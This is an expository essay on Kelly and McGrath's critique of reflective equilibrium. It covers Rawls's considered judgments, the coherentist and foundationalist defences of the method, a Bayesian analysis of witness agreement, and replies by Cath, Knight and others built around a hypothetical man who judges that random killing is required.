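# Kelly and McGrath's "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" and epistemic criticisms of the method

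## The method, and the test Kelly and McGrath set for it

Reflective equilibrium is a method for working out what to believe about a subject such as justice, knowledge or logic. A person starts from judgments she already holds, looks for general principles that would account for them, and revises each in light of the other until they agree. Philosophers also use the name for the resulting agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls it "the only defensible method".

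In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that someone could follow the method without making a mistake and still end up with views that are unreasonable to hold. If so, following the method is not enough to make a belief justified.

The American political philosopher John Rawls named the method and used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to defend his account of a just society. Many writers trace the idea to Nelson Goodman, who proposed in 1954 that we justify rules of logic and induction (reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones) by fitting them to the inferences we accept, and justify those inferences by fitting them to the rules. Schmidt (2024), in *Defining the method of reflective equilibrium*, doubts that Goodman came first. Rawls's version goes back to his 1950 dissertation. Goodman was working out his own version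 at the time, so the two may well have reached the idea independently.

### Three steps

Suppose a surgeon has two patients who will die without transplants, and the organs of a healthy bystander in the corridor would save them both. Most people judge that the surgeon may not kill the bystander to take his organs.

Someone pursuing reflective equilibrium begins by collecting judgments like this one. She might add that an ambulance crew that can reach only one of two accidents should drive to the one with more victims. Next she tries to find principles that would imply those judgments. "Always do whatever saves the most lives" fits her judgment about the ambulance but not the one about the surgeon, because it implies that the surgeon ought to kill the bystander.

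So she has to revise something. She could give up her judgment about the surgeon, or amend the principle so that it requires saving the most lives, but never by killing someone who would otherwise have lived. Then she tries the amended principle on new cases. Perhaps she thinks that a driver may steer a runaway tram away from five people and towards one. The amended principle forbids that, so she has to revise again.

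Defenders of the method say less than one might like about how she should decide which side gives way, as Cath (2016) notes in *Reflective Equilibrium*, which also sets out these three stages and tells the surgeon's story with five patients. A common suggestion is that she should weigh how strongly she holds the judgment against how much the principle explains. Revision also needs some limit. Otherwise, as Beisbart and Brun (2024) point out in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, she could reach equilibrium trivially by picking any theory she liked and changing all her judgments to suit it. They propose that revisions must not change the subject. For example, a theory on which promises have no force at all would hardly be a theory of promises.

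The principles have to account for what she judges, not for the fact that she judges it. If she thinks the surgeon must not kill, the principle has to explain why the killing would be wrong, on the provisional assumption that it would be. Her upbringing might explain why she thinks so, but that explanation is psychological. Rawls allowed people to start with considered judgments at every level of generality, from judgments about particular cases to abstract principles that already seem right to them.

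### What goes in, and how far to look

Goodman placed few restrictions, if any, on the judgments a person may start with. Rawls admitted only what he called considered judgments, and *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt 2022) lists his conditions. The person must want to get the answer right, be calm and clear-headed, and not stand to gain or lose by the answer. She must also either judge with some confidence or hold the judgment steadily over time. In the surgeon's case, the verdicts of the bystander and both patients would be excluded, because their lives depend on the answer.

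Rawls thought that under these conditions the ordinary excuses for a mistake are absent. He compared considered judgments to the rulings of judges and umpires, whose positions we design to encourage impartiality. His conditions all concern the person and her circumstances, not what she judges. Rechnitzer and Schmidt therefore call this a weak filter, which removes judgments with obvious sources of error without ensuring that the rest have anything in their favor. Kelly and McGrath base much of their case on this limitation.

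The method also has a narrow and a wide version. In the narrow version, a person fits principles to her initial judgments and smooths out the irregularities. In the wide version, she considers all the rival principles, the arguments for them, and any relevant background theories, including theories from outside ethics. In the surgeon's case, she would read the best defences of maximising lives saved, the arguments over whether killing is worse than letting die, and perhaps evidence about what happens to hospitals when healthy people are afraid to enter them. Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the wide version, added that the background theories need some support independent of the judgments that already support the principle, because otherwise they add nothing to the case for it.

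Rawls doubted that anyone could survey everything the wide version calls for, so it is an ideal that people approach by degrees. Most defenders still endorse it, and it is the version Kelly and McGrath criticize. Defenders therefore can't answer Kelly and McGrath with the usual reply that critics have attacked the narrow version, which tidies up a person's starting prejudices but otherwise leaves them much the same.

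Defenders of the method are usually read as explaining why agreement of this kind justifies beliefs by appeal to coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified if they support one another enough. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs have justification that does not come from other beliefs. The method is incompatible with the older, more ambitious form of foundationalism, on which the foundations are certain, because it leaves every judgment open to revision. But it is compatible with weak foundationalism, on which some beliefs have a little justification of their own, which further reflection can overturn and coherence can increase. Beisbart and Brun defend a weak foundationalist version of the method.

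### Mapping an outlook, or finding out what is right

Rawls described the method in two ways that are not obviously compatible. On what Scanlon calls the descriptive interpretation, the aim is to identify the conception of justice implicit in a person's judgments. On what he calls the deliberative interpretation, the aim is to find out what to believe about justice itself.

The descriptive aim appears often in Rawls. McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, points to what Rawls called "moral theory", the study of the moral conceptions that people actually have. Someone doing moral theory in this sense sets aside the search for a correct account of right and wrong and treats even her own conception as a fact of human psychology. Scanlon argues that for Rawls the descriptive project depends on the deliberative one, because a person finds out what her conception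 of justice is by working out what to think about justice. Cath is not sure that this would be a good way to find out.

Whether a horrible result counts as a failure depends on the method's aim. If the aim is to describe someone's outlook, the method can succeed completely and still produce a horrible result, because the outlook itself may be horrible. McPherson observes that on this reading it would not matter whether our moral sensibilities are any good at detecting truth. But if the aim is to find out what to believe, a horrible result needs an explanation.

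Kelly and McGrath address the deliberative aim and assume minimal realism, the view that a subject contains truths that are not of our own making. Without some such assumption, a defender could say that the moral truth for each person is whatever she would accept in reflective equilibrium. Anyone who followed the method faultlessly would then be right by definition. The assumption is modest, and many defenders of the method share it. Those who do not can treat the argument as conditional on it.

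### False results and unreasonable ones

Two people who start from opposed judgments may both follow the method without error and reach contradictory beliefs. One of them must be wrong, so the method does not always lead to the truth, which may seem like a flaw.

Kelly and McGrath think this would be a bad objection, because it would count equally against science. If the available evidence were consistently misleading or unrepresentative, careful scientists would reach one false conclusion after another, but we would blame bad luck rather than their method. Similarly, jurors who convict an innocent person on expertly forged evidence may be entirely reasonable in believing that the person is guilty.

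Cath considers a repaired version of the complaint, according to which science at least tends towards truth in normal conditions, while reflective equilibrium does not. He doubts that this would help, since defenders are typically willing to grant that the method is not a reliable route to truth. They claim instead that it yields justified beliefs.

That answer seems fair, but it depends heavily on the method producing justified beliefs, and Kelly and McGrath challenge it on this point. A belief is reasonable, in the sense used here, if it is rational for the person to hold it, whether or not it is true. The jury's belief was reasonable but false. If someone could use reflective equilibrium faultlessly and still end up with a belief that was *not* reasonable for her to hold, the defender could not excuse the result as bad luck with the evidence, because the method was supposed to produce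 reasonable beliefs.

Kelly and McGrath's argument has two parts. The first is the test: if following the method is all there is to forming justified moral beliefs, then nobody who follows it faultlessly can end up with unreasonable ones. The second is the claim that somebody could. Their best-known example is a person who calmly and confidently judges that we are morally required to occasionally kill at random. A defender of the method can dispute the example or the test, and Kelly and McGrath consider one attempt to dispute the test.

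### Modus ponens and fruit flies

Modus ponens is the rule of logic that takes us from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". Suppose someone believes that if his horoscope promises luck, his lottery ticket will win. He reads in his horoscope that he will be lucky and infers that the ticket will win. His conclusion is unreasonable, but he applied the rule perfectly, so we blame his premises rather than modus ponens. A defender of reflective equilibrium could likewise say that if a person begins with appalling judgments and ends with appalling principles, the fault lies with her judgments rather than the method.

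Kelly and McGrath reply that the comparison sets too low a standard. Modus ponens is one rule among many, and no one has ever recommended it as *the* way to investigate a subject, but defenders of reflective equilibrium do recommend their method that way. Scanlon calls it the only defensible method, and Michael DePaul, a prominent defender, calls it the only rational game in town for the moral theorist. We should therefore compare it with our best methods for investigating some other subject.

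Kelly and McGrath give the example of someone who begins studying fruit flies with a number of baseless assumptions about them. She might believe, for instance, that the flies arise spontaneously from rotting fruit (this detail is not theirs). If she applies the best scientific methods properly, she will not keep this belief for long. She will seal some fruit in a jar that flies cannot enter, leave some in the open, and see whether flies appear in both. Applying the methods correctly involves correcting or abandoning such assumptions.

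If misleading evidence happened to favour a baseless assumption, she would then hold it on evidence, and it would be reasonable even if false. This possibility therefore doesn't undermine the example, which shows why the distinction between false and unreasonable results matters so much to the argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the comparison with science to defend reflective equilibrium. A scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism reaches unreasonable findings although he has apparently followed scientific procedure. We do not blame science for him, the reply goes, so we should not blame reflective equilibrium for somebody with an unshakeable commitment to random killing. But Kelly and McGrath are asking only about faultless use of the method, and a scientist who holds on to creationism whatever the evidence has not followed the best scientific methods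 faultlessly. To make the parallel work, the defender would have to show that the person committed to random killing has also broken some rule of reflective equilibrium. Perhaps she has, but the reply does not identify the rule.

Beisbart and Brun object to the test on different grounds. They write that it would be "epistemic alchemy" to expect any process of justification to turn arbitrary input into sensible results. In their view, we may fairly expect the process to lead a person to notice and correct commitments that are unjustified *to her*, given the rest of her position. They add that some starting points may never lead to an equilibrium, in which case the method has not justified anything. Schmidt similarly takes the method to offer an internal kind of justification, a rational entitlement to believe something in light of one's other beliefs. He suggests that Kelly and McGrath's criticism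 rests at least partly on a misunderstanding of this point.

I doubt that the charge of misunderstanding goes very deep.

Kelly and McGrath ask whether a belief is rational for the person who holds it, which is a weaker standard than whether it would be knowledge if true. The dispute is over whether the person's other beliefs alone can determine whether the belief is rational.

The complaint about alchemy has some merit, though. A student of fruit flies can correct her beliefs by observing the flies. Beisbart and Brun treat reflective equilibrium as an account of the general structure of justification and leave the question of which sources of belief deserve trust to other theories. On that view, it does look more like a rule of logic than a laboratory method, and the comparison with modus ponens regains some of its force. But a defender who accepts this view concedes Kelly and McGrath's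 point. If the method needs outside help to tell good starting points from bad ones, following it is not all there is to forming justified beliefs.

Kelly and McGrath qualify the test. A method might be the best one available for a subject without being a good one. If no way of thinking about morality could be relied on to correct baseless assumptions, reflective equilibrium might still be better than its rivals, and the possibility of unreasonable results would not refute someone who claimed only that it is better. But the method's advocates mean to claim more, since a person could accept that weaker claim and still conclude that we have no good way of investigating morality.

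## Whether agreement among beliefs can justify them

Goodman made the boldest claim for agreement, writing of rules and inferences that "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either". Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, a handbook chapter with the same title as Cath's, note that Goodman admitted this justification is circular but thought the circularity harmless.

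Kelly and McGrath point out that Goodman also held that we know nothing about the future, not even that bread will nourish us tomorrow. He could call equilibrium the only justification we need partly because he required it just to sort the inferences we accept from those we reject, not to explain how anyone knows what will happen. But we do know some things about the future, including that tomorrow's bread won't poison us. Kelly and McGrath infer that something besides equilibrium must explain how we know them.

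DePaul held that justified beliefs have to meet some objective standards, and that coherence does not guarantee that a person follows the right ones. *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, illustrates his point with a gambler who sees a long run of black at the roulette table and bets on red because he accepts the rule that runs even out. His inference agrees perfectly with his rule, but the rule is mistaken.

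Goodman's defender can reply that knowledge takes more than reasonable belief. Perhaps equilibrium supplies all the justification, and knowledge requires only that the world also keep following the patterns we expect. The method's claim about *reasonable* belief would then be unaffected. But this reply fits the gambler's case badly, because his inference would be poor even if red came up.

### Astrology and theology

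Coherence is a relation among beliefs, and the statements in a well-plotted novel can also cohere, so it is unclear why coherence among someone's beliefs would indicate anything about their subject matter. Epistemologists call this the isolation objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most if not all influential coherentists try to meet it by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. The philosopher Paul Thagard, for instance, gives observation reports some initial acceptability of their own.

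Ethics has no obvious counterpart to those reports. We don't see that breaking a promise is wrong in the way we see that a cup is red. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that ethics does not need observation. Daniels argued that considered moral judgments resemble theoretical statements more than observation reports, because we support them with reasons and not mainly by describing the conditions in which we made them. He also thought the objection premature, because we can't say whether our moral judgments are reliable until we are nearer to wide equilibrium and have a better idea of what moral facts might be. He may be right, but we would form that idea partly by relying on the same judgments.

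Scanlon considers an astrologer who brings all her beliefs about planets and personalities into equilibrium. We would not think that she had justified them. He explains that astrology includes claims about causes in the physical world, and such claims need support from observation however well they fit together. Moral principles are not claims of that kind, so the astrologer's failure does not show that equilibrium fails in ethics.

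Kelly and McGrath answer with a harder case, a coherent theology that makes no empirical claims. Its adherents don't predict miracles or answered prayers, so no observation could count against their doctrines, and Scanlon's explanation of what is wrong with astrology does not apply. Yet an outsider who learned only that the doctrines are coherent would gain little reason to think that any god fits their description.

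Kelly and McGrath guess that Scanlon would now turn to metaphysics. Theology presupposes the controversial claim that a god exists, but morality, on his view, has no controversial metaphysical presuppositions.

A realist may find this reply hard to accept. Many realists think that moral truths not of our own making are a substantial part of what there is, and many of their opponents reject realism for that reason. Like the theologian, a realist of this sort has coherent beliefs that presuppose something controversial. She could argue that the moral truths she believes in require nothing extra of the world, and the wide version of the method lets her add that argument to her background theories, but it also lets the theologian add her arguments for the existence of God.

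### Brandt's demand

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher and an early critic of Rawls, distinguished how firmly a person believes something from how credible it is. He complained in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that the two correspond in ethics. Someone who adjusts her beliefs to keep the firmest ones may therefore end up with a coherent fiction. Brandt demanded that the starting beliefs be credible for some reason other than their coherence.

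The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the method replies that Brandt's complaint neglects the process. Someone who has worked through every relevant principle and argument surely has more credible views, at least typically, than someone whose views are half-formed and contradict each other. This is plausible, but it only shows that the process improves a person's position. If her views contradict each other, at least one must be mistaken. Removing the contradiction removes that guarantee of error, but it does not follow that her remaining views are credible enough to believe.

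Scanlon, who calls reflective equilibrium the only defensible method, grants that its force depends on the credibility of the judgments it begins with. He adds that even if someone has sought equilibrium conscientiously, we need not conclude that she is justified in accepting the principles she reaches. We have to ask whether her starting points and later decisions were sound. This is a large concession for him to make. It means that someone could use the method faultlessly and still hold unjustified beliefs, unless using it faultlessly requires each step to be sound.

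### Two witnesses

Coherentists have often used the example of court witnesses to show how agreement might produce credibility. Suppose that several unreliable people who have not spoken to each other tell the same detailed story. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis observed in 1946 that their agreement would be very unlikely unless the story were true, because a false witness could have told many other stories. Lewis still thought that each witness needed a little credibility to begin with, but Laurence BonJour, then a leading coherentist, thought in 1985 that they needed none.

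In an invented example, one of ten clerks with keys to a safe has emptied it. Before anyone speaks, each clerk is equally likely to be the thief. Two witnesses then each name a clerk independently. A witness who errs is equally likely to name any of the nine innocent clerks.

Suppose first that each witness is right 10% of the time, which is no better than picking a name at random. In 1,000 such thefts, both witnesses will name the thief about 10 times and the same innocent clerk about 90 times, so they will be right in about 10 of the 100 cases where they agree. Now suppose that each is right 40% of the time. Both will name the thief about 160 times and the same innocent clerk about 40 times, so they will be right in about 160 of the 200 cases where they agree.

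Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same answers. Suppose both witnesses name a clerk called Ruth. We multiply the prior probability that she is guilty by the chance that both would name her if she were. We then divide by that same product plus the corresponding product for her being innocent:

- Each witness right 10% of the time: (0.1 × 0.1²) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.001 ÷ 0.010 = 10%.
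- Each witness right 40% of the time: (0.1 × 0.4²) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4² + 0.9 × (0.6 ÷ 9)²) = 0.016 ÷ 0.020 = 80%.

With the better witnesses, one report would have raised the probability of Ruth's guilt from 10% to 40%, and the second raises it to 80%. With the worthless ones, the probability stays at 10%, even if a hundred of them name Ruth. Two worthless witnesses agree only one time in ten, but they are just as likely to agree on Ruth if she is innocent as if she is guilty, so their agreement is no evidence of her guilt or innocence. If each witness were right only 5% of the time, their agreement would lower the probability of her guilt to about 2.4%.

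Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that, in general, coherence can increase the credibility of independent reports but can't give them credibility if they have none individually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherentism sketches the proof. Suppose neither of two reports, E₁ and E₂, changes the probability of a claim A on its own. Each report is then as likely when A is false as when it is true. If the reports are also independent once we fix whether A is true, we can multiply their probabilities, so the pair is also equally likely either way, and P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A). If each report does raise the probability of A, then under the same independence condition the two together raise it further than either does alone.

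Coherentists have contested the proof's assumptions. Michael Huemer, who published an earlier version of the argument in 1997, later changed his mind. He now thinks a coherentist should say only that a report is worthless when the other witness does not back it up, and he has shown that this is consistent with agreement raising the probability. But this view implies that hearing the first witness already raises the probability a little, since the second may agree. The first report then seems to have a small amount of individual credibility, although a coherentist could say that this derives entirely from the prospect of agreement.

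BonJour may also have meant something weaker by a worthless witness. In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche takes him to mean a witness whose word leaves the probability of the claim at 50%. But among ten clerks, a witness who raised the probability of Ruth's guilt from 10% to 50% would be quite informative. Others reject the probabilistic framework. Ted Poston argues that the result does not carry over to explanatory coherence, where beliefs support one another by explaining one another.

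The analogy between moral judgments and independent witnesses is weak in two ways. A person's moral judgments are not independent, because she got many of them from the same parents and the same culture. The method then has her revise them until they fit, much as witnesses might compare notes until they tell the same story. This makes the coherentist's position worse, since agreement produced by revision is weaker evidence than agreement she finds among her judgments before revising them.

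The other problem is that philosophers usually hold that basic moral truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise. In standard probability theory, a necessary truth has probability 1 whatever the evidence, so agreement among beliefs could not raise its probability. Kauppinen and Hirvelä mention a possible solution, in which the probabilities represent a person's own uncertainty, because a necessary truth may not seem necessary to her. Appealing to explanatory coherence instead avoids the use of probabilities, but false beliefs can explain one another as well as true ones can.

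### What defenders can say

Constructivists close the gap between coherence and truth by giving up minimal realism. On their view, torture is wrong because the belief that it is wrong belongs to a coherent set of moral beliefs. Few philosophers accept this, partly because torture's wrongness does not seem to depend on what anyone believes, and partly because the view implies that torture could be wrong for one person and not for another.

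Folke Tersman defends coherence without changing what makes moral claims true. He argues that if each of my beliefs has support from other things I take to be true, then from my own perspective I have reason to think it likely to be true, and I have nothing else to go on. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord similarly holds that people's beliefs become more justified as they approach wide equilibrium. Kauppinen and Hirvelä reply that this standard is too lenient. An employer might prefer one job candidate to another out of prejudice without believing that he is prejudiced, and his preference may fit everything else he believes. We can criticize his belief even though he sees nothing wrong with it, because he might have formed a better view had he been more open-minded. Tersman's account explains why such a person might be blameless, but that may only excuse his belief without justifying it.

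That leaves weak foundationalism, on which moral judgments are like the witnesses who were right 40% of the time. Daniels had argued that wide equilibrium was incompatible with the foundationalism of the intuitionists, who thought that we know some moral truths without inferring them from others. DePaul disagreed, concluding in *Reflective Equilibrium and Foundationalism* (1986) that the method is compatible with versions of both foundationalism and coherentism. A person can adjust their beliefs in the same way under either theory, but the theories differ over why the result would be justified.

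But a weak foundationalist gives up Goodman's claim that agreement is the only justification needed, and must explain to Brandt where the initial credibility comes from. Joel Pust gives the most generous answer, which is that someone who believes a claim, or to whom it merely seems true, has some justification for it unless she has reason to doubt it. The coherentist William Lycan holds a similar view, as Cath explains, but thinks that this justification is tiny and that the belief cannot support others until the rest of her beliefs support it. These proposals would not satisfy Brandt, because they tie credibility to belief without giving a reason to think that believing a moral claim makes it more likely to be true. They also give the same initial credibility to the theologian's doctrines, anyone's moral judgments, and a sincere belief in random killing.

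Ralph Wedgwood argues that nobody could possess a moral concept such as *wrong* unless some of her intuitions involving it were reliable, and that reflective equilibrium serves to remove the errors. If he is right, a person who understands moral questions at all cannot be wrong about all of them. This is an answer to wholesale doubt, but it helps less with a particular judgment because it does not show which intuitions are reliable. Someone with a few sound intuitions and many bad ones might discard the sound ones.

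Kauppinen and Hirvelä prefer a standard of actual reliability. They suggest that Rawls's filter might give considered judgments some initial justification if it admits only judgments formed in ways that do not in fact tend to mislead people. It is not enough for the person to believe that they don't. This proposal comes closest to meeting Brandt's demand because it connects credibility with truth, but a critic can still dispute whether calm and impartial people tend to judge moral questions correctly.

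Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, add that the credibility need not be there from the beginning. A judgment that a person acquires from observation or testimony during her inquiry can be credible independently of its fit with the rest, and an initial judgment can lose its credibility. Baumberger and Brun therefore require that enough of the beliefs she ends with have some independent credibility, though how much is enough remains in dispute.

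On the reliability view, a person can be wrong about whether she meets this requirement. Her judgments may come from a source that she trusts but that misleads her. She could then follow every step of the method and bring all her beliefs into agreement. Her beliefs would still be unjustified, and she would be unable to tell this from her own outlook.

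## Which judgments the method may start from

Kelly and McGrath argue that this can happen to someone who meets all of Rawls's conditions on considered judgments. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If someone can follow a method faultlessly and end up with views that are unreasonable to hold, following the method is not enough for justified belief.
2. A person follows Rawls's version faultlessly if he starts from all and only his considered judgments and reaches wide reflective equilibrium without making a mistake on the way.
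3. "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly" could be one of his considered judgments.
4. That judgment could survive into wide equilibrium.
5. It would still be unreasonable for him to believe it.

So following Rawls's version of the method is not enough.

Cath calls the man who holds this judgment Bill. Bill is calm and well informed, he never wavers, and he does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. He therefore passes Rawls's tests, which do not restrict the content of a judgment.

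Edward (2022), in the two-page draft *Against evil reflective equilibrium*, thinks the tests limit it indirectly. Anyone who uses the method presumably thinks people ought to use it, and nobody can use it while frightened. A person seeking equilibrium therefore has some reason not to recommend a world full of frightened people. This may count against Edward's example of killing a few people in every crowd. But Bill thinks only occasional killings are required, and a society could have those and still leave its moral philosophers plenty of time free from fear.

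### Testing the method on other people

Kelly and McGrath suspect that considered judgments seem a sensible place to start largely because of the examples that defenders choose. Defenders usually write about "our" considered judgments and pick ones that their readers share. Rawls, for example, picked the judgments that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. We readily agree that moral inquiry could start from these judgments, but this may be either because they are considered judgments or because we can see that they are true, or at least very credible. If the second explanation is right, it may not matter whether they are considered judgments.

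We cannot tell which explanation is right by examining our own judgments, since we take them to be both considered and credible. Kelly and McGrath therefore advise testing the method on someone who holds a judgment in the way Rawls requires, but whose judgment we find not at all credible. Bill is one such person, and McPherson mentions another, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who calmly and stably judges that pain is bad unless it falls on a future Tuesday. Few of us would say that either has a good starting point, yet both would have one if a judgment qualified just by being considered.

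### Having a stake in the answer

Rawls's conditions can also exclude good judgments. Kelly and McGrath give the example of a person of color who judges that skin color should not reduce the consideration someone receives. She stands to gain if this is true, so the conditions don't allow her to start from it. Rawls treated the injustice of racial discrimination as a model of a judgment we can be confident in, so his own conditions would stop some of his readers from starting where he did. They would presumably also stop white people in a segregated society, who stand to lose if the judgment is true.

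The political philosopher Carl Knight (2017), in a textbook chapter also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, points out that a strict ban on personal stakes would end work on social justice, since almost any principle would affect the incomes of the people doing that work. He suggests that they should instead take particular care when rejecting principles that do not serve their interests. On this view, a stake in the answer is a reason for caution, but the person of color can keep her judgment.

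Knight would also drop the requirement of confidence. Suppose he is certain that the state should protect people from terrorism, and less certain that they have rights to privacy, a public trial and a limit on pre-trial detention. If he can start only from what he is certain of, he might end up with principles that permit almost anything in the name of security. Rechnitzer and Schmidt go further and would remove Rawls's filter altogether. They think the process of reflection can produce reasonable views without it.

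These changes help the person of color, but they do little about Bill, because he may still start from his confident judgment. Without the filter he may also start from his hesitant judgments, which could make a difference if he feels some faint unease about killing.

Both problems arise because good conditions for judging do not guarantee good judgments. Bright light helps most people tell red apples from green ones, but it doesn't help someone who is color-blind, and a person with good eyes can often tell them apart at dusk. A defender might point out that Rawls also required the *ability* to reach the right decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the method gives being reasonably well informed as an example of this ability, and Bill is well informed. If ability means being good at telling right from wrong, Bill presumably lacks it, but then we cannot apply the test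 without first deciding which moral judgments are good.

### Considered judgments or justified ones

Kelly and McGrath compare two rules for choosing a starting point. The considered-judgment rule has a person start from all and only her considered judgments, while the justified-judgment rule has her start from all and only the judgments she is justified in holding at the time. The justified-judgment rule handles both examples well, because Bill has to leave out his judgment about killing, if we assume it is unjustified, and the person of color can use her judgment.

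One motive for preferring the considered-judgment rule is that it is easier to apply and to defend to opponents. Bill can check whether he is calm and whether he has changed his mind lately, and so can we. But if we tell him that his judgment is unjustified, he will say the same about ours.

Kelly and McGrath do not think this saves the rule. A rule can be easy to apply and still be wrong, as "believe whatever your mother told you" would be. The considered-judgment rule is also harder to apply than it looks, because people often fail to notice when they stand to gain from a judgment. McPherson cites the philosopher Timothy Williamson's argument that no method allows its users to always tell whether they are following it. McPherson also points out that reflective equilibrium already holds people to some standards they may not accept, such as consistency. It seems arbitrary to leave everything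 else to whatever a person is disposed to think. Even if we can never persuade Bill, that does not make his judgment a good place to start.

The other motive is to avoid appealing to a special moral faculty. If a judgment can serve as a starting point just because someone holds it calmly and confidently, nobody has to explain how we recognize moral truths. The justified-judgment rule does require explaining what makes some starting points more reasonable than others. Kelly and McGrath accept that this brings back the old epistemological questions, along with the pressure to posit something mysterious. They add that the answers to these questions may be more interesting than the pursuit of equilibrium, and they wonder whether a method that depends on them should still be called reflective equilibrium.

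Cath finds this too pessimistic. Views like Pust's and Lycan's, which give every belief a little justification, do not require a special faculty and can let coherence provide most of the justification. Cath may well be right, but the explanation would still come from a theory of justification and not from the method.

### Does Bill get a little credit too?

If every belief starts out slightly justified, so does Bill's, and Cath concludes that the justified-judgment rule would not exclude it. Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, describe the "garbage in, garbage out" objection as the charge that the method provides no principled reason for relying on some inputs rather than others. Giving every belief the same slight initial justification does not provide such a reason.

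Whether Bill's judgment keeps its credibility depends on what else he believes. If he otherwise believes roughly what most people do, the judgment will conflict with nearly all his other beliefs, and he should give it up. But if most of his other moral beliefs support random killing, they and the judgment will strengthen one another, just as our moral beliefs do.

Cath thinks the trouble extends beyond this theory. If a justified belief can be false, it is hard to see why it couldn't also be monstrous. Kelly and McGrath could restrict the starting points to what people know, since nobody can know something false. But then their objection would be close to the complaint that the method can lead to false beliefs, which they agree is a bad objection.

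Kelly and McGrath can reasonably reply that they object to unreasonable results, not to monstrous ones as such. If some version of Bill is justified in his starting judgment and reasons well from it, his conclusion is presumably reasonable, however horrible, and the justified-judgment rule has worked as it should. Their objection to the considered-judgment rule requires only that another version of Bill could start from a judgment that is considered but unjustified.

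### Wrong without being unreasonable

Cath doubts that such a person could keep his belief through faultless reflection and still be unreasonable. If Bill's outlook is as close to ours as it can be, reflection will soon remove the one perverse judgment. The judgment might survive if many of his other moral beliefs are perverse too, or if he is far more confident of it than of anything else. But then Bill is very unlike us, and Cath finds it much less obvious that his belief is unreasonable. It would be unreasonable for *us* to hold that belief, because we are aware of overwhelming reasons against random killing, but perhaps Bill cannot see those reasons and we are blaming him for ignoring them.

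Kelly and McGrath warn that we may approve of a starting point because of what we know about it. Cath applies this warning to their own argument, saying that we may condemn an end point for the same reason. He also notes that they give no argument for calling Bill unreasonable, presumably because they think he obviously is.

But some versions of Bill are easier to excuse than others. Suppose he grew up in an isolated sect where every adult he trusted told him random killing was a duty. His belief may well be reasonable, but if so, that is partly because of their testimony, much as misleading evidence can make it reasonable for a scientist to believe something false. Now suppose nobody taught him this. His other moral beliefs are ordinary, but he is overwhelmingly sure about random killing, for no reason he can give, and he abandons one decent judgment after another to keep that belief. This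 looks unreasonable even if we try hard to see things his way. Yet if the method tells people to resolve conflicts by keeping whichever convictions they hold most strongly, he has followed it faultlessly.

A defender could insist that even this Bill is rational by his own lights. But McPherson describes a character called Hopeless, who is confident that his moral judgments are most credible when they are unstable and formed in conditions that encourage bias. By his own lights, Hopeless should avoid anything like reflective equilibrium. So if rationality is entirely a matter of a person's own lights, the method is not rational for everyone.

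### Leaving the matter to reflection

Knight complains that Kelly and McGrath focus so much on Bill's starting point that they neglect the process. He thinks that sustained reflection on rival principles and background theories is extremely likely to remove a judgment as bad as Bill's. That may be true, but their argument needs only a possible case in which the judgment survives. He also denies that the method *leads* Bill to his view, since Bill held it already, and suggests blaming the life that produced it. But we use a method to find out what to believe, including whether to keep the beliefs we already have. It therefore counts against the method if it leaves Bill's view in place, even though he held that view before he used it.

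Knight also makes the comparison with a creationist scientist. In his version, the scientist also believes that religion obliges him to ignore any contrary evidence, which makes it even clearer that he is not following the best scientific methods.

Knight's objection to the justified-judgment rule is more serious. He is very sure that no fellow citizen should starve if we can prevent it, but he finds it hard to point to any evidence for this. Starving people suffer and die, but those facts alone do not establish that anyone ought to feed them. If we may start only from judgments that we have evidence for, we may have to leave out some of the best ones. Knight thinks he may start from a judgment if it seems plausible to him before he theorizes, and that he should then test it by reflection.

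One possible answer is that a judgment can be justified without evidence of the kind Knight has in mind. Many philosophers think some moral judgments can be justified this way. They would still have to explain why Knight's judgment about starvation is one of these and Bill's is not, since Bill finds his own judgment plausible.

Kenneth Walden's *In defense of reflective equilibrium* (2013) argues that critics misunderstand the method. Knight draws on Walden's view that we cannot settle the standards of an inquiry before we conduct it. On this view, we work out what counts as justification during reflection, with all the relevant theories available. This is sensible, since nobody could finish a theory of justification before starting to think about ethics.

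But the justified-judgment rule does not require anyone to do that. Bill's judgment may be unjustified before anyone has worked out why, just as people had unjustified beliefs long before there were epistemologists. To defeat the objection, a defender would have to say that reflection *makes* standards of justification correct rather than merely helping us find them. Bill's own reflection might then settle which standards apply to him. If those standards favored his judgment, we could say that our standards do not, but not that he had made a mistake.

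### Anna and Bella

Kauppinen and Hirvelä try a different defense. They imagine Anna, who starts with Bill's belief, seeks reflective equilibrium, and still holds the belief at the end. Bella holds the same belief but has never reflected on it. They grant for the sake of argument that both beliefs are unjustified, and ask whether Anna still deserves some credit.

They think there is. Anna has the right idea of which circumstances tend to mislead people, and she has considered whether she formed her belief in such circumstances. She has tested the belief against her other convictions and against principles that she has arguments for. It is hard to say what more she could have done. Kauppinen and Hirvelä conclude that reflective equilibrium is a method of responsible inquiry, and that someone can inquire responsibly and still end up with an unjustified belief. We might reasonably trust Anna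 less because of what she believes, but we should not criticize how she inquired.

They add that inquiry should aim at understanding as well as justified belief. A person might know that it is wrong to bomb innocent civilians even though her moral principles permit it. But she would not understand *why* it is wrong, and could not say in a principled way what would have to change for it to be permissible. Someone who brings her principles and judgments into agreement is better able to do both.

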